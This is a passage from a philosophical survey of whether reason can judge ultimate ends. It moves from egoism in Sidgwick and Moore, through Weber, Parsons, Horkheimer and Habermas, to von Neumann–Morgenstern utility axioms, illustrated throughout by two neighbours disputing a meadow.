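David Phillips, summarising his book on Sidgwick in *Symposium on David Phillips’s Sidgwickian Ethics*, thinks that Sidgwick's arguments support a view of this weaker kind, with both agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. Skelton similarly finds decent support for the claim that one ought to promote one's own happiness, but little for the claim that one ought to promote nothing else. This verdict seems right. But on such a view Bloggs must weigh his own pain against Jones's, and neither of Sidgwick's axioms specifies how much more heavily his own should count. If he counts it four times as heavily, he should still hand over the medicine, since 40 is less than 50, but if he counts it six times as heavily, he should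 keep it.

### The egoist whom Sidgwick could not refute

Sidgwick thought that whether a utilitarian can argue an egoist out of egoism depends on how the egoist states it. Some egoists claim that their happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", for instance by saying that nature designed them to seek it. The utilitarian can answer that, from that point of view, one person's happiness is no more important a part of the good than another's equal happiness. A more careful egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, and Sidgwick saw no way to argue him out of this. The utilitarian can still point out the pleasures of keeping utilitarian rules and the pains of breaking them, but this recommends the general happiness to the egoist only as a means to his own.

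Sidgwick supported the careful egoist by observing that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", so each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction is unimportant in determining what it is rational to aim at. This is a weak argument for egoism. Skelton points out that the egoist's opponents don't usually deny that people are distinct, and that this distinctness could at best justify some preference for oneself, not concern only for oneself.

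Sidgwick also noticed that egoists can be asked for the same kind of proof they demand of utilitarians. If the utilitarian has to explain why I should give up my happiness for someone else's, the egoist may have to explain why I should give up a pleasure now for a greater one of my own later. The question is especially hard for those who agree with Hume that the self is a series of feelings, since it is unclear why one part should make sacrifices for another. Sidgwick didn't press it, because on the common-sense view, looking after oneself needs no justification.

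### Moore's refutation

Moore argued against the form of egoism that holds one's own greatest happiness to be the only good thing there is. He thought this view lay at the bottom of Hobbes's ethics and that few writers still held it. He first distinguished it from two doctrines that he thought people confused with it. One was selfishness, since an egoist in Moore's sense may love his neighbour if that is the best way to be happy himself. The other, which he called egoism as a doctrine of means, was the advice to pursue one's own happiness as the best means to some further end, such as everyone's happiness.

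Moore's argument turns on the phrase "my own good":

1. When I get something that I call my own good, what belongs to me is the thing, or my having it. Its goodness doesn't belong to me.
2. So "this is my own good" can only mean that my having it is good absolutely, and not merely good for me.
3. If it is good absolutely that I should have it, everyone else has as much reason as I have to aim at my having it.
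4. So if one person's happiness ought to be that person's sole ultimate end, it must be the sole good, and the only thing that anybody ought to aim at.
5. Egoism makes this claim about every person's happiness. It therefore implies that "an immense number of different things are, each of them, the sole good".

Only one thing can be the sole good, so the conclusion is a contradiction if there are at least two people whose happiness is not the same thing. Moore offers a dilemma against Sidgwick's careful egoist, who says that his happiness is the ultimate end "for himself". If the egoist's happiness is good in itself, it is part of the universal good, and others have reason to promote it too. If it isn't, he has no reason to pursue it himself. Moore considers four things that "for himself" could add: that the end will belong only to him, that it is the only thing he ought to aim at, that he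 desires it or thinks it good, or that it is especially fitting for him to aim at what will be his. Moore thinks that in every case the aim is rational only if it serves something good absolutely.

Moore was just as critical of the hope that God might reconcile egoism with utilitarianism. If the two contradict each other, he says, no change in the facts can make them consistent. This objection works against the exclusive principles in Skorupski's first formulation, but not against the weaker ones. Moore thought that, once one drops egoism, the profoundest problem in ethics is only that there isn't enough good to go round. Choosing between one's own good and another person's is then no different in principle from choosing which of two other people to please.

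Sidgwick and Moore disagreed about what it takes to get from one's own good to everyone's, as their responses to John Stuart Mill show. Mill had argued that because each person's happiness is good for that person, the happiness of all must be good for all of them taken together. Sidgwick replied that many desires, each for a different part of the general happiness, do not add up to anyone's desire for the whole, and he filled the gap with the axiom of benevolence. Moore agreed that Mill's premises lead only to egoism, and that Mill needed the claim that the happiness of all is the good of *each*. Sidgwick, however, treated the missing claim as a substantial principle that an egoist can decline to accept without contradiction, while Moore thought the meaning of "good" made that impossible.

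### Where the contradiction comes from

We can test whether egoism contradicts itself by writing out its claims. Let R(x, y) mean that person x has an ultimate reason to promote person y's happiness. Applied to Ana and Ben, egoism implies that R(Ana, Ana) and R(Ben, Ben) are true and that R(Ana, Ben) and R(Ben, Ana) are false. These four claims are consistent, just as Ana can own her house and Ben his without either owning the other's. "Sole ultimate end for Ana" and "sole ultimate end for Ben" are different predicates, so they can apply to different things.

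Moore's third step, together with his claim that an end worth pursuing must be good absolutely, adds the rule that if R(x, y) holds for one person x, it holds for every person x. R(Ana, Ana) then implies R(Ben, Ana), which egoism denies. So egoism is inconsistent with the rule, but yields no contradiction without it. The rule amounts to saying that all reasons are agent-neutral, which egoists by definition reject.

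The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made a similar reply in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942). His egoist grants Moore the notion of absolute goodness and admits that if an experience of his own is good, an exactly similar experience of someone else's is equally good. But he denies that he has the same duty to produce both. He thinks that he ought to produce good experiences in himself, that others ought to produce them in themselves, and that nobody has a direct duty to produce them in anyone else. This view is consistent, though it contradicts Moore's doctrine that one should produce as much good as possible regardless of who gets it. Skelton notes two other ways the egoist can avoid contradiction. The egoist can follow Sidgwick and say that his happiness is good only from his own point of view, or he can say, without using the word "good", that the fact that something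 would make him happy gives him a reason to pursue it.

Moore therefore needed independent support for the claim that reasons are agent-neutral. Part of it came from his view that goodness is a simple, unanalysable property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) compares it with squareness: an object can't be square from one point of view and not from another. If so, "good from my point of view" makes no sense. But a tree can be to the left of Ana and to the right of Ben, and Moore had to show that what matters to a person's choices is like squareness rather than like being to the left. Sidgwick had defined "good" as what one ought to desire, and different people could, without contradiction, be said to have different things they ought to desire.

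Simple goodness would not be enough to refute Broad's egoist anyway, since he accepts it. Moore also needed a link between what is good and what people ought to do, and in *Principia Ethica* he provided it by defining "one ought to do this" as "this will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell objected in a review that Moore's own test rules out this definition. Moore had argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant", because one may know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Likewise, Russell's objection went, one may know that an act will produce the most good and still sensibly ask whether one ought to do it. Moore accepted the point. In his next book, *Ethics* (1912), he said that no argument could prove an egoist wrong, though he found it self-evident that people should always do what is best on the whole, however bad it is for themselves. By then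 he agreed with Sidgwick about how much one can prove against the egoist, and disagreed with him only about what is self-evident.

Moore's dilemma still has some force as a charge of arbitrariness. If my happiness is worth pursuing because of what happiness is like, the egoist has to claim that its being *mine* makes all the difference, since other people's happiness is like that too. Skelton uses Sidgwick's own standards to press the point. Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to care about the happiness of one's family, nation or species alone, and he called it immoral to say that a state need only pursue its own interest, but he didn't criticise the individual egoist in the same way. This is a good reason to doubt that it is rational to care only about one's own happiness. It is a weaker objection to giving one's own happiness some extra weight, and it doesn't show that either attitude is inconsistent.

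### Can an egoist recommend egoism?

The defence so far treats egoism as a set of claims that are true or false. Non-cognitivists deny that moral principles work this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that moral judgements express attitudes, and that sincerely calling something good involves some commitment or motivation to pursue it. If they are right, an egoist who tells everyone to pursue their own happiness might have incoherent attitudes even without contradictory beliefs.

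The Australian philosopher Brian Medlin argued along these lines in *Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism* (1957). He granted that nobody can prove an ultimate moral principle and asked what an egoist wants when he urges egoism on everyone. When the egoist urges it on himself, he expresses the wish to come out on top whatever happens to Tom, and when he urges it on Tom, he expresses the wish that Tom come out on top whatever happens to the egoist. He therefore both cares and doesn't care about the same people, and wants incompatible outcomes. Medlin's egoist has in effect adopted everyone's ends at once. People can have conflicting desires without being irrational, but they cannot coherently adopt all of them as aims. The egoist could make his aims coherent by explaining that he really wants everyone to be happy and thinks the best way to achieve this is for everyone to pursue their own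 interests, but he would then hold egoism only as what Moore called a doctrine of means.

Jesse Kalin replied in *In Defense of Egoism* (1970) that one can judge that someone ought to do something without wanting them to do it. In his example, I see that my chess opponent can put my king in check by moving his bishop. I judge that he ought to make this move, but I don't want him to, so I sit quietly and hope that he misses it. An egoist can likewise judge that Tom ought to pursue Tom's own happiness while hoping that he does it badly.

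A follower of Medlin could object that "ought" in chess only means "would help him to win", whereas making a moral judgement involves being in favour of the act. That may be true of morality, but rational egoism is a thesis about what people have reason to do, and the chess player's "ought" is enough to state it. Kalin's egoist often has to keep his principle to himself, because openly advising his rivals would harm his own prospects. If a morality has to be something people can teach each other, his principle is a poor candidate for one, but it can still be consistent.

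Suppose that Ana and Ben are egoists, and that the wetland would make her happy and the pasture would make him happy. Ana judges that she ought to open the gate and that Ben ought to keep it shut, and Ben agrees on both points. They could agree completely about who ought to do what and still pull the wheel in opposite directions. Ana would contradict herself if she added that Ben ought to stand aside, but egoism doesn't require her to add it. She only has to want him to stand aside, and, like the chess player, she would be wise not to tell him the best way to jam the wheel.

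The same defence applies if their final ends are the wetland and the pasture themselves rather than their own happiness. To turn their quarrel into a contradiction, one would have to show that Ana's reason for wanting the gate open must also be a reason for Ben to want it open. Moore tried to derive this from the meaning of "good". In 1970 Thomas Nagel argued against purely agent-relative reasons, starting instead from how a person must think of themselves among others.

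## Social theory from Weber to Habermas, 1904 to 1981

In the decades between Moore and Nagel, economists and sociologists took up the dispute over ends for their own reasons. They mostly explained conduct by supposing that people choose means to ends, and they treated the ends as given. This raised the question of whether a science of society can tell people which ends to have, and the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) answered that it cannot. It also raised the question of how a society of people with unrelated ends holds together, which the American sociologist Talcott Parsons (1902–1979) thought nobody who takes ends as given can answer. Two German philosophers, Max Horkheimer and Jürgen Habermas, thought that reason can do more than Weber allowed.

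### Weber's two kinds of rational action

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, Weber divides social action into four types. Action is instrumentally rational when people use their expectations about things and other people as conditions or means for attaining ends they have calculated. It is value-rational when they act from a conscious belief that a way of acting is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. The other two types are emotional and habitual action.

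Ana is being instrumentally rational if she opens the gate because that makes a flood more likely. If she also refuses ever to help drain a marsh, even one she knows others will drain tomorrow without her, that refusal is value-rational. Weber remarks that value-rational action always looks irrational from the instrumental standpoint, and more so the more absolute the value is, because the person pays less attention to consequences.

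An instrumentalist can try to account for Weber's second type by saying that Ana's end is to avoid draining marshes, which she is certain to achieve by refusing. That works, but it makes instrumentalism less informative, since one can supply such an end for almost anything people do on purpose. Either way, the second type provides no way of choosing between values. Two value-rational people with opposed convictions may be harder to reconcile than two calculating ones, because neither will trade a conviction for something else.

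### What science can do about values

Weber wrote *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904) when he and two colleagues took over a journal of social science and social policy. In it he gives reason a larger role in assessing ends than his reputation suggests. Science can find out whether a given means will achieve an end. If no available means will, it can criticise the end indirectly, as pointless in present circumstances. It can work out what a person would have to give up, among other things they value, to achieve the end. It can also spell out the ideas behind the end and test them for consistency, until the person sees which ultimate standards they would have to accept. Whether to accept those standards is then up to their will and conscience. An empirical science, he writes, "cannot tell anyone what he should do", only what he can do and, sometimes, what he really wants.

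This limit also applies to compromises. Weber insists that a middle course isn't scientifically truer "even by a hair's breadth" than the most extreme party ideals. Ana and Ben might have good reasons to agree to flood half the meadow, but they couldn't claim to have shown through hydrology or economics that it was right.

In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), Weber claims that the validity of a norm and the truth of a factual statement are different in kind, so no amount of evidence for a factual statement can establish a norm. He does not rest this claim on the fact that people disagree about values, and he points out that specialists may disagree more about how to read a damaged inscription than people do about whether somebody is a scoundrel. He still thought values were worth discussing, because people are often wrong about their opponents' values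 and even their own, and discussion can uncover what really divides them. It may also show that they hold what he calls "unbridgeably divergent ultimate evaluations".

Weber's best example is a syndicalist, or revolutionary trade unionist. If an opponent proved to him that his strikes wouldn't improve the workers' position and would strengthen the reactionaries, that would defeat his case if his end were higher wages. But a consistent syndicalist wants above all to keep certain convictions alive, in himself and in others, and to prove by acting on them that they are more than swagger, so failure in the outside world is no objection to his position. Weber says the man isn't mad and can be right from his own point of view. Science can only state his position in its most consistent form and trace its preconditions and effects.

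Weber describes irreconcilable conflicts between ends as a war between gods. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students, he contrasts the command in the Sermon on the Mount to turn the other cheek with the principle that one must resist evil or share responsibility for its victory. He says that nobody can refute either one scientifically, and that each person has to decide "which is God for him and which is the devil". He resented being called a relativist for this. He thought that whoever serves one of these principles offends the other, whereas a relativist might say that both are fine in their place.

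It is doubtful whether Weber had shown this. He has a strong argument that empirical science cannot settle disputes over ultimate values, but Kant and Sidgwick never supposed that it could. The further claim that nothing else can settle them needs a separate argument. In 1904 he allowed that judging the validity of values might be a task for speculative philosophy, and in 1917 he said that his restriction on science would hold whatever one thought about the theory of value. Leo Strauss, a political philosopher, complained in *Natural Right and History* (1953) that proving irreconcilable conflict would take a work on the scale of Kant's first *Critique*, and that Weber offered only examples. The examples do make lasting divergence plausible. Weber's narrower claim about science has held up better, though Hammersley (2017) reports that most sociologists now reject his value neutrality, and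 argues that they do so largely because they misunderstand it.

### Robbins and the neutrality of economics

The British economist Lionel Robbins applied a similar restriction to economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he defined the subject as the study of behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. This definition covers a monk dividing his day between prayer and gardening as much as a manufacturer, and it is neutral between their ends. An economist can tell people what they give up by choosing one thing and whether their choices are consistent.

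Robbins thought that analysis could often help people who disagree about means, but that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine—or live and let live", depending on how much the difference matters to them and how strong their opponents are. He also denied that economists could observe whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Ben may insist that his utilities should be tripled because he feels the loss of a pasture more keenly than Ana would feel the loss of a wetland. An economist who accepts Robbins's view can record what each would pay or give up, but can't tell from this who feels more.

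Robbins's reasoning has the same kind of gap as Weber's. Economists have nothing to say about which end is better, but people might argue about ends in some other way, so blood and toleration are not the only options. Economists can also do quite a lot for opponents who are inclined to live and let live. They can point out joint losses, such as the cost of Ana's and Ben's guards, without taking a side in the dispute over the meadow.

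### Parsons's utilitarian dilemma

Robbins assumed a society in which people already trade, keep accounts and mostly live in peace. Parsons wanted to explain why they do. In *The Structure of Social Action* (1937), he rejects the belief that individuals pursuing their private ends will automatically satisfy everyone's wants as far as possible, a belief he traces through the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer.

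Parsons (1937) begins with the smallest unit of conduct, the act. In *The Unit Act of Action Systems*, an act involves an actor, an end, and a situation made up of means the actor can control and conditions the actor cannot. It also involves a "normative orientation", some standard by which the actor selects the means. In the theory Parsons is attacking, the only such standard is efficiency. He calls this theory utilitarian, which is misleading because he doesn't mean the doctrine that one ought to maximise happiness. *Overcoming Structure and Agency* lists the four features by which he defines the theory. It is atomistic, treats action as rational, is empiricist, and makes ends random. The same paper reports Charles Camic's objection that this is a poor description of Bentham and Mill, and replies that Parsons's real target was individualism, especially the rational actor of economics. That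 reply seems fair, and Parsons's argument matters here because its target is close to instrumentalism.

The argument has two parts, which Parsons's readers often run together. The first is about order, and he takes it from Hobbes's account of the state of war:

1. People take whatever means they believe will achieve their ends most efficiently. No other standard limits their choice.
2. Their ends are random, which is to say that nothing in the theory connects one person's ends with another's.
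3. Other people's labour, property and obedience are useful for almost any end.
4. Force and fraud are often efficient ways to get them.
5. So rational people will use force and fraud unless something stops them, and will arm themselves because they expect others to do the same.

Most societies are more orderly than this, so Parsons concludes that the theory leaves something out. Hobbes tried to explain order by introducing a sovereign. Parsons objects that when Hobbes's people agree to have a sovereign, they consider the whole situation, although the theory has described them as pursuing their own ends in their immediate surroundings.

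The second part, the dilemma itself, concerns where ends come from. If actors choose their ends, and the choice is an independent factor in what they do, then ends are random. To avoid this, a theorist has to say what determines ends, and the only candidates in the theory are the conditions of action. Some theorists therefore derive ends from heredity and environment, and others from what the actor knows about the situation. Either way, Parsons says, the end stops being an independent factor and choice disappears from the explanation. Habermas further concluded, in a passage quoted on the blog Social Theory Applied (2013), that on neither version can actors make mistakes "in a sense other than the purely cognitive". They can be wrong about the facts, as Hume's fruit-lover is, but not in what they aim at.

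Both horns of Parsons's dilemma are weaker than they look. He infers that people's ends are unrelated from the fact that the theory states no relation between them. This inference relies on the empiricist feature, by which a theory is meant to describe concrete conduct completely, so that whatever it omits doesn't exist. An economist who takes wants as given need not claim that the theory is complete, and can leave open how people's ends are related. The second horn depends on the assumption that if an end has causes, the actor doesn't choose it. But Ben may want pasture because he grew up on a farm and still choose it in the ordinary sense, having thought about the alternatives and being able to change his mind.

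Random ends don't produce the war either. *Overcoming Structure and Agency* says, in defence of Parsons, that independent people could not cooperate because their objectives would differ. But different objectives often make cooperation easier. Suppose Ana and Ben have to decide whether to keep each of two meadows, a lower and an upper, wet or dry. Ana still wants both wet and Ben wants both dry, but they care about the meadows to different degrees.

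| | Worth to Ana if wet | Worth to Ben if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Lower meadow | 10 | 3 |
| Upper meadow | 2 | 10 |

If they toss a coin for each meadow, Ana can expect 6 and Ben 6.5. If they agree to flood the lower one and drain the upper one, each gets 10. But if Ben valued the meadows as Ana does, at 10 for the lower and 2 for the upper, their payoffs would add up to 12 whatever they did, and neither could improve on the coin toss without the other losing. So they can trade only because they differ about which meadow matters more. Francis and Charles fought over Milan because they had the same tastes.

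Parsons can fairly insist that the bargain over the meadows is worth something only if each of them keeps to it. If Ben drains the upper meadow and then secretly jams the lower gate, he gets 13. The problem of order therefore comes from the first premise, that only efficiency limits people's choice of means.

### Shared values as the way out

Parsons's solution was that members of a society share ultimate values, which regulate both their ends and the means they allow themselves. Vanderstraeten (2018), in *Continuity and Change in Parsons' Understanding of Rationality*, describes how Parsons distinguished norms of efficiency from norms that people respect as moral obligations, and wanted to make sociology the science of "ultimate common ends". A man who thinks theft is wrong doesn't calculate his chance of being caught each time he passes an open window. If enough people are like him, the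 sovereign has much less to enforce. Shared values also address the case that Hobbes's answer to the Fool left unresolved, in which someone can break an agreement safely, because people who have internalized the rule don't look for such opportunities.

Parsons's explanation of why most people behave decently most of the time is plausible, and probably better than fear alone. If people grow up with ends that fit together, the practical conflict between them changes too. But if Ben hasn't internalised the rule, Parsons can explain how others came to share it and why his neighbours disapprove of him without showing that Ben reasons badly. Weber had already seen this difficulty. He wrote that one can explain why Chinese astronomers reached their results without showing that the results were correct. Similarly, a history of how people acquired their morals doesn't show that those morals are correct.

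Late in life, Parsons went further. According to Vanderstraeten, he wrote that the universe of values is "not devoid of rational organization" and that commitment to values has a rational component independent of instrumentality. He was right that values usually come in systems, with some more basic than others, but a code of vendetta can also be a very consistent system. Such organisation gives someone who already accepts the system a reason to accept its particular rules, but it doesn't give an outsider a reason to accept the system.

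Habermas found the same weakness in any account that builds norms out of individual calculations. In another passage that Social Theory Applied quotes, he says such calculations can at best lead everyone to find a common norm desirable, and that "a norm's desirability does not explain the obligating force of valid norms". In his view, that force depends on people recognising a norm together, for reasons. He thought Parsons had understood this about social order, but had still modelled action on an isolated individual who applies values when choosing means.

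### Horkheimer's two kinds of reason

Horkheimer (1895–1973) directed the Institute for Social Research, which began in Frankfurt and gave the Frankfurt School of social theorists its name. The school never accepted Weber's restriction. Hunter (2018) recounts in *Science as a Vocation, Philosophy as a Religion* that German sociologists, including a Frankfurt contingent, met in Heidelberg in 1964 for the centenary of Weber's birth, and that some of those present repudiated his ideal of value-free scholarship.

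In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Horkheimer called the ability to calculate, classify and fit means to ends subjective reason. People who reason only in this way take their ends more or less for granted, and if they consider them at all, they ask only whether those ends serve their own interest or survival. Objective reason is the older idea that there is a rational order in the world, in nature and in relations between people, and that one can judge a life or an institution by how well it fits that order. Plato, the medieval scholastics and Hegel held versions of it. On this view, reasoning about means is only part of reason, and people can ask which ends are worth having as readily as how to achieve them. Horkheimer counted Weber on the subjective side because Weber recognised no rationality that could discriminate between ends.

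He thought that the decline of objective reason had harmed politics and everyday life as well as theory. Justice, equality and tolerance were once supposed to be requirements of reason. If reason is only subjective, saying that freedom is better than oppression is like saying that red is more beautiful than blue, and people keep these ideals only out of habit. The case for majority rule is also weaker, because without some idea of what makes a decision reasonable, the majority is merely the stronger side. Even a man who walks by the river for pleasure has to explain that the walk is good for his health and will make him fitter for work.

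Some of Horkheimer's complaint is about consequences, which can't show that objective reason exists. It may be true, however unfortunate, that nobody can prove a tyrant irrational. As Foot argued, a villain need not be inconsistent. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written during the war, Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno credit the Marquis de Sade with openly saying what others covered up, that one cannot derive a fundamental argument against murder from reason. They were describing what reason had become, but they didn't supply the missing argument.

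It is hard to say what objective reason would be today. The old systems rested on beliefs about God or the cosmos that few of Horkheimer's readers held, and he did not ask them to return to those beliefs. He criticised the Catholic philosophers of his day for wanting to revive the ideas of Thomas Aquinas on the grounds that modern society needed firm values. Adopting a doctrine because it is useful treats truth as a means, as subjective reason does. He also quoted the American lawyer Charles O'Conor, who defended slavery before the Civil War by appealing to nature, justice and philosophy. Horkheimer took the speech to show how hollow these words had become. But slaveholders had long claimed nature's support, including in periods when the words supposedly still had substance.

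Horkheimer ended by recommending that each kind of reason criticise the other, and he refused to offer a new system. This is honest, but it does not settle Ana and Ben's dispute. If she says that wetlands belong to the rational order of things and he says the same of pasture, they now contradict each other and need a way to find out who is right. Until they have one, each is treating their own judgment as the standard of reason, like Hobbes's card player who calls his longest suit trump.

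### Habermas on talking to succeed and talking to understand

Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant in Frankfurt, thought his teachers had looked for reason in the wrong place. They had contrasted a mind that masters objects with a mind that grasps the order of the world, but both pictures involve a single mind facing a world. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he looked for reason instead in communication between people, where one person makes a claim and another can accept or reject it.

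Habermas distinguishes two attitudes people can take towards each other. In action oriented to success, I treat your likely behaviour as a fact to reckon with, and try to influence it by whatever works, such as a threat, a bribe or a lie. He calls this strategic action when it concerns other people. In action oriented to understanding, which he calls communicative, I still have ends of my own, but I pursue them only on condition that we can coordinate our plans by agreeing about the situation, and I try to get your agreement by giving reasons. The distinction depends on how people get each other to go along, so a selfish person can act communicatively, and a philanthropist who manipulates donors acts strategically.

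A speaker who acts communicatively makes three claims at once. Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a student in his seminar to fetch a glass of water. The student can refuse by disputing the *truth* of something the request assumes, saying that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the class ends. He can dispute the request's *rightness* under the norms that apply to them, saying that the professor has no business treating him like an employee. Or he can dispute the professor's *sincerity*, saying that the professor doesn't want water and is only trying to make him look foolish. A speaker who makes a request in good faith undertakes to back up each claim if challenged, the first two with reasons and the third with consistent behaviour.

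Habermas therefore has a broader idea of rationality than Weber. On his account, a person is rational if they can defend what they say and do against criticism, and claims about norms are open to criticism just as claims about facts are. If Ana tells Ben, "You ought to leave the gate open," Ben can contest the claim, and Ana must be ready to support it with a reason other than that she wants it open.

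### From arguing to a principle for norms

The claim that will interest an opponent of instrumentalism is that arguing already commits people to something. Habermas set out this argument most fully in an essay on discourse ethics in 1983, building on the work of his friend and colleague Karl-Otto Apel (1922–2017). It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who argues that a norm is justified claims that there are good reasons for it, which others could recognise too.
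2. Getting people to agree by lying to them, threatening them or silencing the critics doesn't show that there are such reasons. Habermas points out how odd it is to say "Using lies, I finally convinced him". One would have to say that one talked him into it.
3. So anyone who argues seriously presupposes certain rules: everyone able to speak may take part, may question any claim and may express their own needs, and nobody may coerce anyone.
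4. A person who argues against these rules relies on them in doing so. Apel calls this a performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone asserts and what they have to assume in order to assert it.
5. Given these rules, and an understanding of what it is to justify a norm, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept what its general observance would mean for the interests of each.

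The last step gives a test like Kant's, except that people have to carry it out together and consider one another's actual interests. A landowner can't decide alone that his tenants could accept his rule.

The third step is persuasive, at least for arguments meant to find out what is true or right. The move to the fifth is much more questionable. Habermas himself makes part of the objection when he argues against Apel that rules people can't avoid in a discussion don't automatically govern what they do outside it. A dictator could follow those rules in a seminar and still ignore them when he governs. In *Ethics and Dialogue* (1986), the philosopher Albrecht Wellmer argued that rationality requires us to consider arguments regardless of who makes them, whereas our moral obligations are to people, regardless of their arguments. So I may be rationally required to hear your argument without being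 morally obliged to share the water with you.

### The person who won't argue and the person who argues to win

Suppose Ben doesn't argue. When Ana asks him to justify keeping the gate shut, he shrugs and goes on jamming the wheel. He has asserted nothing, so he hasn't contradicted himself.

Apel answers that a sceptic who refuses to argue raises no objection that anyone needs to refute. If he gives a reason for refusing, he has started to argue. If he refuses consistently, he can no longer check his own beliefs, because thinking is a kind of argument with oneself. Apel concludes that the presuppositions of argument have an ultimate justification, because no one can deny them without contradiction or derive them from anything else without circularity. Habermas thinks this claims too much. He treats the presuppositions as hypotheses about what competent speakers do, which stand as long as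 nobody finds an alternative. His own reply to the sceptic is more sociological. The sceptic can avoid philosophical argument, but he grew up in a family and a language, and every day he makes and answers claims with people he needs. Habermas says he could escape this entirely only through suicide or serious mental illness.

Both replies work against someone who gives up reasons entirely, but Ben doesn't have to do that. He can discuss the weather with Ana and cattle prices with his brother, and check his own beliefs carefully, while keeping quiet about the gate. Habermas and Apel can show that a general policy of silence is ruinous, but, like Hobbes replying to the Fool, they have no answer to someone who makes an exception only when it is safe.

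Someone who talks only to win is a different case, since he does make claims. Ben might tell Ana that wetlands breed fever, without believing it, to frighten her off. Habermas argues that such talk is parasitic on honest talk, because the lie works only if Ana thinks Ben is sincere. If she knew that he would say whatever kept the gate shut, she would learn nothing from his words. This seems right, and it means that strategic speech couldn't be the only kind. But the liar can depend on honest speech without being irrational, just as a forger depends on real banknotes and may know perfectly well what he is doing. Kant's deposit-keeper was parasitic in the same way, and Kant needed the moral law to condemn him.

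A further problem, which Apel noticed, is that the charge of parasitism applies only to hidden strategy. Someone who openly threatens or bargains hard deceives nobody and doesn't rely on being mistaken for a sincere arguer. Ben, for example, may say, "Open that gate and I'll sell my half to a quarry." Apel took this to show that Habermas could not do without the ultimate justification he had rejected. It may show only that the parasitism argument doesn't cover open bargaining.

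In *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* (2001), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath agrees with Habermas that people who reasoned only strategically could not establish a language, and that following social norms is a form of rational action in its own right. But he rejects the principle in the fifth step, and sees nothing in the presuppositions of argument that guarantees moral discussion will end in agreement. When people do converge, he thinks the explanation lies in what they stand to lose by failing to settle on a common rule. In *Following the Rules* (2008), he gives a new answer to the question of why anyone should follow norms at all. He argues that people can plan and deliberate as they do only because they have language, and that they have language only because they hold each other to rules. A rational agent therefore could not discard the disposition to follow norms and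 still plan and deliberate in this way.

Heath's answer is more modest than Apel's and easier to accept. But it concerns a general disposition, which Ben can have even if he has learned the norms of people who drain marshes.

Habermas didn't expect discussion to lead people to share the same final ends. He distinguished the question of which norms are in everyone's interest from the question of what is worth pursuing in life. He thought people could discuss the second question rationally only against the background of a particular way of living. Where a conflict touches no interest that everyone shares, he allowed that the parties may have to bargain, and asked only for terms of bargaining that they could all accept. Ana and Ben might agree on a coin toss without guards, for reasons each could give the other, but one of them would still lose the meadow.

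## What decision theory and game theory prove about opposed preferences, from 1944

Mathematicians and economists worked out what follows if reason can't judge ends, while philosophers and sociologists argued about whether it can. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions that coherent preferences should meet, whatever they are preferences for, and developed a theory of how coherent people should play against each other. Later theorists proved when rational people must hold the same beliefs, and that a group can't always combine its members' preferences into one consistent ranking. Coherence rules out some disagreements about facts, but it doesn't rule out opposed ends.

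### Four axioms and their mirror image

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that produce each of several outcomes with a known probability. Opening the sluice gate is a lottery in this sense, with a 0.8 chance of a wet meadow and a 0.2 chance of a dry one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms for such preferences:

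1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes the lottery worse.

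Their representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine these utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose the meadow can also be half flooded. Ana likes a wet meadow best and a dry one least, so we can set these at 10 and 0. We then ask her to compare a half-flooded meadow for certain with a gamble between a wet meadow and a dry one. If she finds them equally good when the chance of a wet meadow is 0.7, the half-flooded meadow is worth 7 to her.

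Suppose Ben ranks every lottery in the opposite order. If Ana's preferences satisfy the axioms, Ben's do too. He can compare any two lotteries if Ana can, and a ranking without loops still has none when reversed. The half-flooded meadow still ranks between the other two, and he finds it as good as the same lottery Ana does, because reversing an order preserves ties. If replacing A with B never makes a lottery worse for Ana, it never makes one better for Ben. Multiplying Ana's utilities by −1 gives utilities that represent Ben's preferences, and adding 10 to remove the negative numbers makes them 0 for wet, 3 for half flooded and 10 for dry.

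The theorem's axioms limit the form of preferences but not their content, because ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms whatever numbers we assign to the outcomes. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger can therefore satisfy them too.

The axioms exclude some preferences that many people have. The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous example in 1953. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between 34 tickets in a hundred that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many now choose the larger prize. The only difference between the two choices is that 66 tickets, which paid $2,400 whatever the person chose, now pay nothing whatever the person chooses. Independence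 implies that those tickets shouldn't matter, so this pair of preferences violates it. The opposite pair violates it too, because reversing someone's preferences doesn't change whether they are coherent.

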